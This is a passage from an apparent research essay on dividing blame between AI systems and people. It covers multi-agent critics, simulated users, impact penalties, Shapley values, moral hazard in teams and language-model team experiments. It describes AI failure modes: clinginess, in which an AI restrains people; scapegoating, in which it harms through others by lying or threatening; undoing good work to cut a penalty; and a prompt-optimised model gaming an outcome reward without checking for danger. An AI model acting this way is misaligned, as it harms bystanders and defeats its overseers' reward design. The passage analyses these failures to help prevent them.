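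Broaddus and colleagues had data on real reactions to three types of automated car, but fitted a separate model for each type and scenario. They tested each model on trials of the same kind, so the tests don't show whether it could predict reactions to a type of car it had not seen. Every model's average squared error was below 1, out of a possible 4. That standard is easy to meet, because a model that always predicted no acceleration or braking would score 1 at worst.

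Models trained on traffic data can also mistake coincidence for reaction. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) describes a model that identified two cars slowing down in neighbouring lanes as interacting, when both were responding to a traffic light. If an AI had been driving one of those cars, a critic trained on such data might have credited it with slowing the other.

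### Language models as stand-ins for people

Developers who test AI assistants often use a language model to play the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks. The best simulator scored 76.0 on an index of similarity to human users, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. The simulated customers were too cooperative. When the assistant made a mistake, they tended to change their approach quietly instead of objecting, and the assistant succeeded more often with them than with people.

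Models newer than those in the study may be more realistic, although Zhou and colleagues found that, outside the GPT family, more capable models were not reliably better simulators. An investigator who used such a simulator to estimate harm would probably underestimate the AI's contribution, because the simulated bystanders would adapt to the AI's mistakes more readily than real people do.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an assistant's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the user. The simulated users represented speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English least accurately, so harm estimates based on them could be less accurate for some groups than for others.

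Language models predict the direction of an effect better than the variety of people's responses, as *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) found in experiments on business decisions. At the junction, variety can matter as much as the average. If 90% of drivers brake when the AI drives on and 10% don't, the risk is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.64. A simulator that always returns the typical response, braking, gives a risk of 0.6 and never produces the crash in which both drive on.

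Specialised training can reduce this problem. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) presents Chiron, a model trained partly on 63 social science studies. On 15 studies not used in its training, its error in predicting the spread of people's responses was 0.0755, compared with 0.125 to 0.164 for the alternatives. However, those tests did not measure how people respond when an AI changes its behaviour towards them.

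When a simulator trained on encounters with an old AI is used to test a new one, the results can also reflect the old AI's behaviour. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) traces this to labels that developers attach to conversations after they end. In its example, customers buy one product 80% of the time when an assistant recommends it and another product 20% of the time. The old assistant recommended each equally often, so half the conversations ended in a purchase. A new assistant that always recommends the first product would make a sale 80% of the time, but a simulator trained on the labelled conversations predicts 50%.

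A developer might label every human who drove on at the junction as "aggressive", even though the humans in the log drove on only because the AI had braked. The log has no case where the AI drove on too. A simulator set to model an aggressive driver could fill in that case by having the human drive on in front of the AI, which no real driver did.

Tennenholtz and colleagues recommend describing the simulated person only by traits fixed before the encounter, such as patience, or updating the person's state step by step from what has happened so far. They also suggest giving the simulator information about the new AI's policy. In tests on two sets of conversations, simulators built in these ways worked well with assistants whose behaviour was new to them.

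Any such correction is limited if it relies on old data alone. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) proves that if an AI system learns that its environment has changed, and an observer doesn't know how, the observer can't use the system's past behaviour to rule out any decision it might make. Knowing more about the change, or having seen the system in several environments, narrows the possibilities. The theorem concerns AI systems, but someone predicting how drivers will treat an unfamiliar kind of car faces a similar problem.

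New experiments could help, but an operator may have little reason to run them. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) finds that a designed test is worthwhile when existing data leave the best action uncertain, or when a simulator keeps going out of date as the world changes. The junction log already shows that the AI should brake, because braking lowers the risk from 0.6 to 0.2. The missing case affects only how much credit the AI gets for braking, which matters to an investigator but not to an engineer choosing what the car should do.

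### Critics without other people's actions

A designer could try to avoid the trouble caused by other people's actions by leaving those actions out of the critic. In *Local Advantage Actor-Critic for Robust Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Lyu and Amato (2021) give each agent a local critic whose inputs are state information and that agent's own action. Its predictions average over the other agents' actions. Trained on the junction log, such a critic would learn a risk of 0.2 for braking and 0.6 for driving on. If the AI brakes half the time, its average risk is 0.4, so the advantage of braking is 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, the same as the earlier figure that allowed for the human's reaction.

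The published method would not reach this result from the log alone. Xiao and colleagues train each local critic with the help of a central critic, which scores joint actions and favours those with the best predicted results for the team. At the junction, the central critic would have to score the case where both drive on. If its estimate of the risk were 0, it would rate that case as the best available, and the local critic would be trained on the same mistake.

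*F2A2* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2020) removes the central controller. Each agent learns to predict the others' actions from its own observations, and the paper uses this approach to build a decentralised version of COMA. But the other agents still take part in the training, and the method assumes that no two agents have conflicting interests, which is false for the robot and person A, whose corridor it blocked.

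An AI can instead learn alone, treating people as part of its surroundings. Amato notes that such decentralised learning is the only option when no central training phase is available, and that it also works when agents compete. It would let the AI car learn from real traffic that braking lowers the risk by 0.4. But because the critic never receives the driver's action, the calculation can't divide that 0.4 between the car's braking and the driver's reaction.

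## What happens when blame becomes a penalty

Blame changes behaviour once it carries a penalty. A designer can subtract an AI's blame from its reward during training, and a court or insurer can make a person pay for theirs. The AI and the person then both have a reason to keep their own blame low, which they can sometimes do without reducing harm.

### Penalising an AI for its effects

An impact penalty is a term that a designer subtracts from an AI's reward to penalize the changes the AI causes. It is meant to limit the damage if the designer has given the AI the wrong goal. An AI whose only goal is a full cauldron might flood the whole room to keep the cauldron full. If changes reduce its reward, the AI has a reason to fill the cauldron and do nothing more. But the designer has to decide which changes count as the AI's.

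The simplest rule compares what happens with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. This is a difference reward with "do nothing" as the default action, and it works well for a single choice that nobody reacts to.

When people do react, the rule counts their reactions as effects of the AI, so the AI can lower its penalty by stopping people from acting. Safety researchers call this clinginess. At the junction, the AI's braking may lead the human to drive on, which adds 0.08 to the crash risk. If the AI is penalized λ for each unit of risk, it would give up as much as 0.08λ in reward to keep the human from driving on, perhaps by blocking the human's lane.

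Doing nothing is also a strange baseline. Engineers whose AI did nothing would probably repair or replace it, so the comparison would include whatever the replacement did. The baseline can even give an AI a reason to undo its own good work. Suppose a robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before the vase breaks. Once it has the reward, it can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing.

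A designer could try to take people's choices out of the penalty by comparing the real outcome with one in which the AI does nothing and people still behave as if they had seen it act. Their choices are then the same in both cases and cancel out. This works only if the AI's actions don't change what people can do. Suppose the AI pushes a vase across a table and a person on the other side decides to smash it. In the comparison, the person still tries to smash the vase, but it is out of reach and survives. The vase breaks only in the real outcome, so the AI is penalized for the person's decision.

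Comparing one step at a time solves this. At each step, the designer asks what the AI's latest action changed, given everything that had already happened. The push counts as the AI's action. By the next step, the vase is within the person's reach whether or not the AI does anything more, so smashing it counts as the person's choice. The rule also has to ignore harms that never occur. Otherwise, an AI that knocked a vase off a table and caught it would be penalized for the breakage that would have followed if it had stopped after the knock. The number of simulations grows with the number of steps but not with the number of people, so this approach takes much less computation than calculating Shapley values for a crowd.

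The step-by-step rule misses delayed effects. If an AI puts a vase on a moving belt and the vase breaks a minute later, the belt is by then part of the background and the AI receives no penalty. The designer can fix this by running each comparison through to the end. But the penalty then includes the person's choice again, because without the push the person would have had no vase to smash. To penalise the AI for the belt but not for the person's choice, the designer has to specify which parts of the world are agents.

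That distinction gives an AI that isn't penalized for what people choose to do a reason to cause harm through them, which researchers call scapegoating. At the junction, an AI that brakes could wave the human through. This raises the risk from 0.12 to 0.2 without increasing the AI's penalty, because the human chose to drive on. In more serious cases, the AI could lie to people or threaten them.

One objection is that an AI penalised for people's reactions wouldn't necessarily restrain them, because restraining people is itself a large change and would be penalised too. It may instead prefer actions that people react to less, which could be good. But the designer would need a way to measure whether people did less than they otherwise would have, and an AI that planned far enough ahead could make sure in advance that nobody could react.

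The compromise suggested earlier, penalizing the AI only for foreseeable reactions that add to the harm, also leads to clinginess, because the AI still gains by preventing those reactions.

### Would Shapley values solve the problem?

The designer needs a rule to distinguish an AI that forces someone at gunpoint to break a vase from one that moves a vase near someone who then freely decides to break it. One early guess was that a solution might use some equivalent of the Shapley value.

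To test this, let the broken vase be a harm of 1, and suppose an absent AI neither threatens anyone nor moves anything. A person who is present responds as they really would, breaking the vase if threatened in the first story and if they can reach it in the second. Without the AI, the vase survives in both stories, so v({person}) and v(∅) are 0. Only v({AI}) is in doubt, because it depends on what an absent person does.

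| What an absent person does | v({AI}) | AI's share | Person's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| minimises the harm | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| follows self-interest | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The coalition values are the same in both stories, so no formula that uses only those values can distinguish coercion from a free choice.

If being present means repeating the recorded action, the AI's share does differ between the stories, but in the wrong direction. The calculation then assumes that the person at gunpoint would break the vase even without the threat. If absent people are assumed to minimise the harm, the AI's share is 0 for making the threat and 0.5 for moving the vase, which makes the threatened person a scapegoat.

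The usual difficulties with coalition values would also return for every plan the AI considered. With one AI and ten people, each plan would have 2,048 coalitions to value. The Shapley value divides the joint part of a harm, but clinginess and scapegoating come from an earlier decision about whether one party's choices count as another's effects.

### Making the human driver pay

People respond to penalties too. Mu and Najib include responsibility in each agent's utility:

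uᵢ = payoffᵢ − λ · Dᵢ.

Here Dᵢ is agent i's Shapley share of the responsibility, calculated assuming that outsiders minimise the risk, and λ is the penalty per unit of blame. Mu and Najib use this utility to look for Nash equilibria, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own behaviour.

If both cars drive on at the junction, the human's share is 0.24. If the AI brakes and the human drives on, the risk is 0.2 instead of 0.12. The human accounts for the whole difference, so the human's share is 0.08 and the AI's is 0.

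For example, a human might value saved time at 5 and lose 10 in a crash. By driving on, the human would add 0.4 to the risk of a crash if the AI also drives on, and 0.08 if the AI brakes.

| AI car | Human's gain from driving on, before the penalty | Human's blame for driving on | λ needed to make the human brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| drives on | 5 − 4 = 1 | 0.24 | above 4.17 |
| brakes | 5 − 0.8 = 4.2 | 0.08 | above 52.5 |

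The AI's caution gives the human less reason to be careful, because it reduces both the danger of carelessness and the blame for it. If the human can't see the AI but knows how often it brakes, the required λ rises steadily with the AI's caution. It is 16.3 for an AI that brakes half the time and 40.4 for one that brakes nine times in ten.

A penalty that looks strong enough can therefore fail to change behavior. Suppose a regulator sets λ at 5 for both parties, and the AI's operator has the same costs as the human. Braking is then the AI's best choice whatever the human does, so the human drives on. They would have done the same without the penalty, which only adds 0.4 to the human's costs per encounter.

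If only time and crashes matter, this is not a bad outcome. The human saves 5 by driving on, which raises each party's expected loss by 0.8, or 1.6 in total. With λ at 10, the human's penalty would equal the expected loss that driving on adds for the operator, and the human would still be right to drive on.

A regulator might want both cars to brake for other reasons, such as a worry that drivers who get used to pushing past AI cars will do the same to other people. In that case a flat fine for failing to brake on ice would work better than a share of the blame. Any fine above 4.2 would make this human brake, whatever the AI did.

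### Why shares that add up weaken incentives

Charging this kind of penalty requires knowing what each driver did. Economists have studied the opposite case, in which nobody can see how hard each team member works and pay can depend only on the team's output. Holmstrom showed in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that dividing the whole output among the members leaves them with too little reason to work.

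Suppose two people produce an output equal to the sum of their efforts, and an effort of e costs the person making it e²/2. The surplus, output minus total cost, is highest when each makes an effort of 1, since the last bit of effort then costs exactly what it produces. Output is 2, the total cost is 1, and the surplus is 1. But if the two split the output equally, each gets only half of what their extra effort produces, so each chooses e to maximise e/2 − e²/2, which gives an effort of 0.5. Output falls to 1, the total cost to 0.25, and the surplus to 0.75.

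*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) gives a complete proof that no rule for dividing a team's output, equal or not, makes the best efforts an equilibrium if the payments always add up to the output. The proof applies to any team of two or more whose output rises smoothly with each member's effort, with no increasing returns, and whose members find extra effort increasingly burdensome. It covers even rules with sudden jumps, such as bonuses for reaching a target, which a simpler argument from calculus wouldn't cover.

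The proof depends on not knowing who reduced their effort. Suppose output in the example falls from 2 to 1.9. Either person could have caused this by cutting their effort from 1 to 0.9, which saves them 0.095. To deter both, the rule has to cut each person's pay by at least 0.095, or 0.19 in total. But output fell by only 0.1, so if the team receives all the output, total pay can fall by only 0.1.

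The same reasoning applies to harm if care is the effort and avoided harm is the output. Two parties who always split the harm equally will each take half as much care as they should.

Holmstrom's condition that payments add up to the output, called budget balance, corresponds to the Shapley value's efficiency axiom. With a full record of what everyone did, though, Shapley shares give better incentives than an equal split, because each party pays in full for the harm they add by themselves. If the parties' harms add together, as the efforts do in this example, both have enough reason to take care.

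The incentives are too weak when part of the harm is joint. Suppose the human and the AI's operator each lose 10 in a crash, and λ is 10. If the AI drives on, the human adds 0.4 to the crash risk by also driving on, an expected loss of 4 for each party. The Shapley penalty is only 2.4, because it charges the human for half of the joint part. The human's own expected loss and the penalty add up to 6.4, but the two parties' combined expected loss is 8. A human who values the saved time at between 6.4 and 8 will therefore drive on, even though the time is worth less than the combined loss.

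Charging the human the full difference reward of 0.4 would fix this. The penalty would be 4, and only drivers who valued the time at more than 8 would drive on. But if the AI is also charged for its full effect, the two charges come to 1.2 units of blame, although only 0.88 was avoidable. The money can't all go back to the parties according to what they did, since that would undo the incentive. It could go into a public fund that pays every road user the same amount.

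Charging full effects also fails when harms overlap. At the blocked hospital lane, for example, neither party would pay anything.

Holmstrom's solution is a principal, an outsider who runs a payment scheme that doesn't balance the budget. He suggests that this gives firms whose owners are partly separate from their workers an advantage over partnerships. In the two-person example, each person could get 0.9 if output reached 2 and nothing otherwise. If both work fully, they receive 1.8 of the 2 they produce, and each has 0.4 left after the cost of effort, so neither wants to slack.

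This scheme also has problems. If neither person expects the other to work, both will do nothing, because reaching the target alone would cost 2. The principal would also gain if the team narrowly missed the target. At an output of 1.9, the principal would keep all of it. A public body funded by fines for harm would have a similar conflict of interest.

Penalising everyone whenever harm occurs is even harder to defend when it applies to bystanders. In Border's model, outcomes don't depend on chance, so nobody misses the target if everyone works. At the junction, the cars crash 12% of the time even when both drivers brake, so the rule would sometimes penalise drivers who had both braked.

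*Multi-Agent Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example of how expensive full incentives can be. A project succeeds half the time if one of two people works on it, and 75% of the time if both do. Working costs each of them 0.25, and success is worth 1. If one is already working, the other adds only 0.25 to the chance of success, so only the whole reward would cover their cost. The same is true for the first person, so getting both to work would take twice the reward. The principal does better to hire one person for half the reward.

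*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives the general formula for the share a worker needs, which is the cost of their effort divided by how much that effort adds to the chance of success. The less the effort adds, the larger the share they need. This is why the human at the junction needed such a high λ when the AI braked. The gain from driving on was 4.2, and the blame was only 0.08.

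Holmstrom's solution assumes that people don't mind risk. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, shows that it doesn't generally work when people are risk-averse. He finds that a "massacre" contract, which punishes every member but one when the result is poor, produces the best efforts in the widest range of cases among budget-balancing schemes for risk-averse teams. Fear of punishment makes everyone work, but after an unexplained accident the contract would penalise people whether or not they had been careful, which would break the Blackstone principle that uncertainty should never increase anyone's blame.

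### Language models in Holmstrom's problem

Malenfant (2026) turned this problem into a text game in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*. Each player has a case with several options and can see how valuable each one is. One option is unsafe, but only another player can find out which. A player can either pay for that information about someone else's case or answer a question about their own for a reward of 0.35. Players who paid can post a warning on a shared board, and then everyone chooses an option. The team succeeds only if every player picks the most valuable safe option.

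In the most controlled test, a scripted partner ensured that the team succeeded if the model asked and failed if it didn't. Malenfant varied the cost of asking, k, and the model's share of a team reward worth 1, α. Asking benefits the team as a whole if 0.35 + k is less than 1, but it benefits the model only if

α > 0.35 + k.

With an equal share of 0.5, for example, a self-interested model should stop asking once the cost exceeds 0.15.

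Three models followed this boundary closely. Across nine costs, the share at which each model began to ask most of the time differed from the prediction by an average of 0.013 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.024 for Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The next table shows how often they asked when asking left them 0.05 worse off, made no difference, or left them 0.05 better off.

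| Model | 0.05 worse off | No difference | 0.05 better off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 68.9% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.8% | 100% | 100% |

Other models were less selfish. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 asked more than half the time at every share Malenfant tested. Fable 5 asked in 97.9% of the cases where it lost by asking, and Opus 4.8 in 46.3%. Both had answered every question about the payoffs correctly, so they weren't miscalculating. In some of their written explanations, they acknowledged the loss and prioritized protecting the other player.

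But this generosity depended on the setting. In the full game, with no scripted partner, Fable 5 asked 55.6% of the time when asking carried no deduction, 5.6% when the deduction was 0.15 and never when it was 0.40. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that accepts a loss to help others in one test will do so elsewhere.

Another experiment shows that rewarding only the outcome can teach a model a shortcut. Malenfant used GEPA, a tool that repeatedly rewrites a model's instructions to improve its score, on Muse Spark 1.1. Team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the model's rate of asking fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The model had learned to rely on visible value, because the unsafe option in these games always had the highest. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant broke this link, and to 0% when the lowest-valued option became the unsafe one. An AI penalised only when harm occurs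 could similarly learn to avoid harm under familiar conditions without learning to check for danger.

Malenfant's alternative, CREDIT, replays pairs of games that look identical but have different unsafe options. It rewards asking according to how much the information improves the result. Five models trained this way kept asking under all three arrangements, although the smaller ones often failed to use the warnings they received. The method is close to a difference reward, and it requires running the same encounter again with one action changed, which an investigator of bystanders cannot do.

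### When better behaviour brings more blame

Even with a perfect record and no budget problem, a blame formula can penalise an agent for improving. Triantafyllou and colleagues (2021) define performance monotonicity to rule this out. If everyone else's behaviour stays the same, an agent that switches to a policy with an equal or better result should not get more blame. They prove that no method can guarantee this while also satisfying efficiency, symmetry and invariance (their name for the null-player axiom), three of the properties behind the Shapley value.

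Their proof uses two agents with three options each, which we can call doing nothing, a half measure and a full repair. Restated as harm, the outcomes are:

- If both do nothing, the harm is 2.
- If at least one makes the full repair and nobody takes the half measure, the harm is 0.
- If anyone takes the half measure, the harm is 1.1, whatever the other does.

If both agents do nothing, either could have prevented all the harm, so symmetry and efficiency give each a blame of 1. If the first agent takes the half measure instead, the harm falls from 2 to 1.1, but the second agent can no longer make any difference. Invariance therefore gives the second agent no blame, and efficiency gives the first agent all 1.1, so reducing the harm has raised the first agent's blame from 1 to 1.1.

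This is a defensible description of what happened, because the half measure got in the way of a full repair. But using it as a penalty creates a bad incentive, because an agent that couldn't make the full repair would do better to leave the harm at 2.

The problem also appeared in one of their simulations, the grid task in which a second agent can override the first at a cost. The researchers trained the second agent with either an accurate or an inaccurate model of the first. An accurate model led to the best decisions, so a method that encourages good behaviour should have blamed the second agent least in that case, but the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index did not.

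For example, suppose an AI controls a barrier at a junction. Lowering the barrier prevents any crash but causes delays worth 0.05. With the barrier up, a careless driver creates an expected harm of 0.08 and a careful driver creates none. If the driver is careless, the AI should lower the barrier. The next table compares the AI's blame under three methods, using Triantafyllou and colleagues' definitions. Marginal contribution is how much the AI alone could have reduced the harm, and average participation is a method they introduce.

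| AI's choice with a careless driver | Harm | Marginal contribution | Shapley value | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lowers the barrier | 0.05 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| leaves it up | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.015 | 0.023 |

Under the Shapley value, the AI gets more blame for lowering the barrier, the safer choice, than for leaving it up. If the AI lowers the barrier, the delay could have been avoided only if the driver had been careful and the AI had left the barrier up, so they split the blame equally. If the AI leaves it up, the driver could have prevented all the harm alone and bears most of the blame. An AI trained on Shapley penalties would therefore leave the barrier up.

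Marginal contribution always satisfies performance monotonicity, but it has the faults that come with blaming each agent for its full effect. When Triantafyllou and colleagues tested it on four agents in the graph task, it assigned too much total blame if any one agent could have fixed the problem, and none if at least two had to change together.

Average participation lies between marginal contribution and the Shapley value. It takes every group of agents, finds how much that group could have reduced the harm, and divides this amount equally among the members who matter. A member matters if their behaviour makes a difference to at least one group. The method then averages over all the groups. With two agents who both matter, each one's blame is

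⅓ × (what the agent could have prevented alone + ½ × what both could have prevented together).

Its guarantee is weaker than full performance monotonicity, because a better result is only sure not to bring an agent more blame if the same agents still matter. In the repair example, the second agent no longer matters after the half measure, so the guarantee doesn't apply. The first agent's blame still falls, from 1 to 0.73, but it would have risen to 1.27 if the half measure had reduced the harm only to 1.9.

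Average participation also leaves some of the harm unassigned. When both cars drive on at the icy junction, the AI gets 0.41 and the human 0.28, which leaves 0.19 of the avoidable 0.88 unassigned. When both block the hospital lane, each gets 0.17, and two thirds of the harm is unassigned. A designer who only wants to change behaviour can make up for this by raising λ, but a court that has to compensate the patient needs another way to decide who pays the rest.
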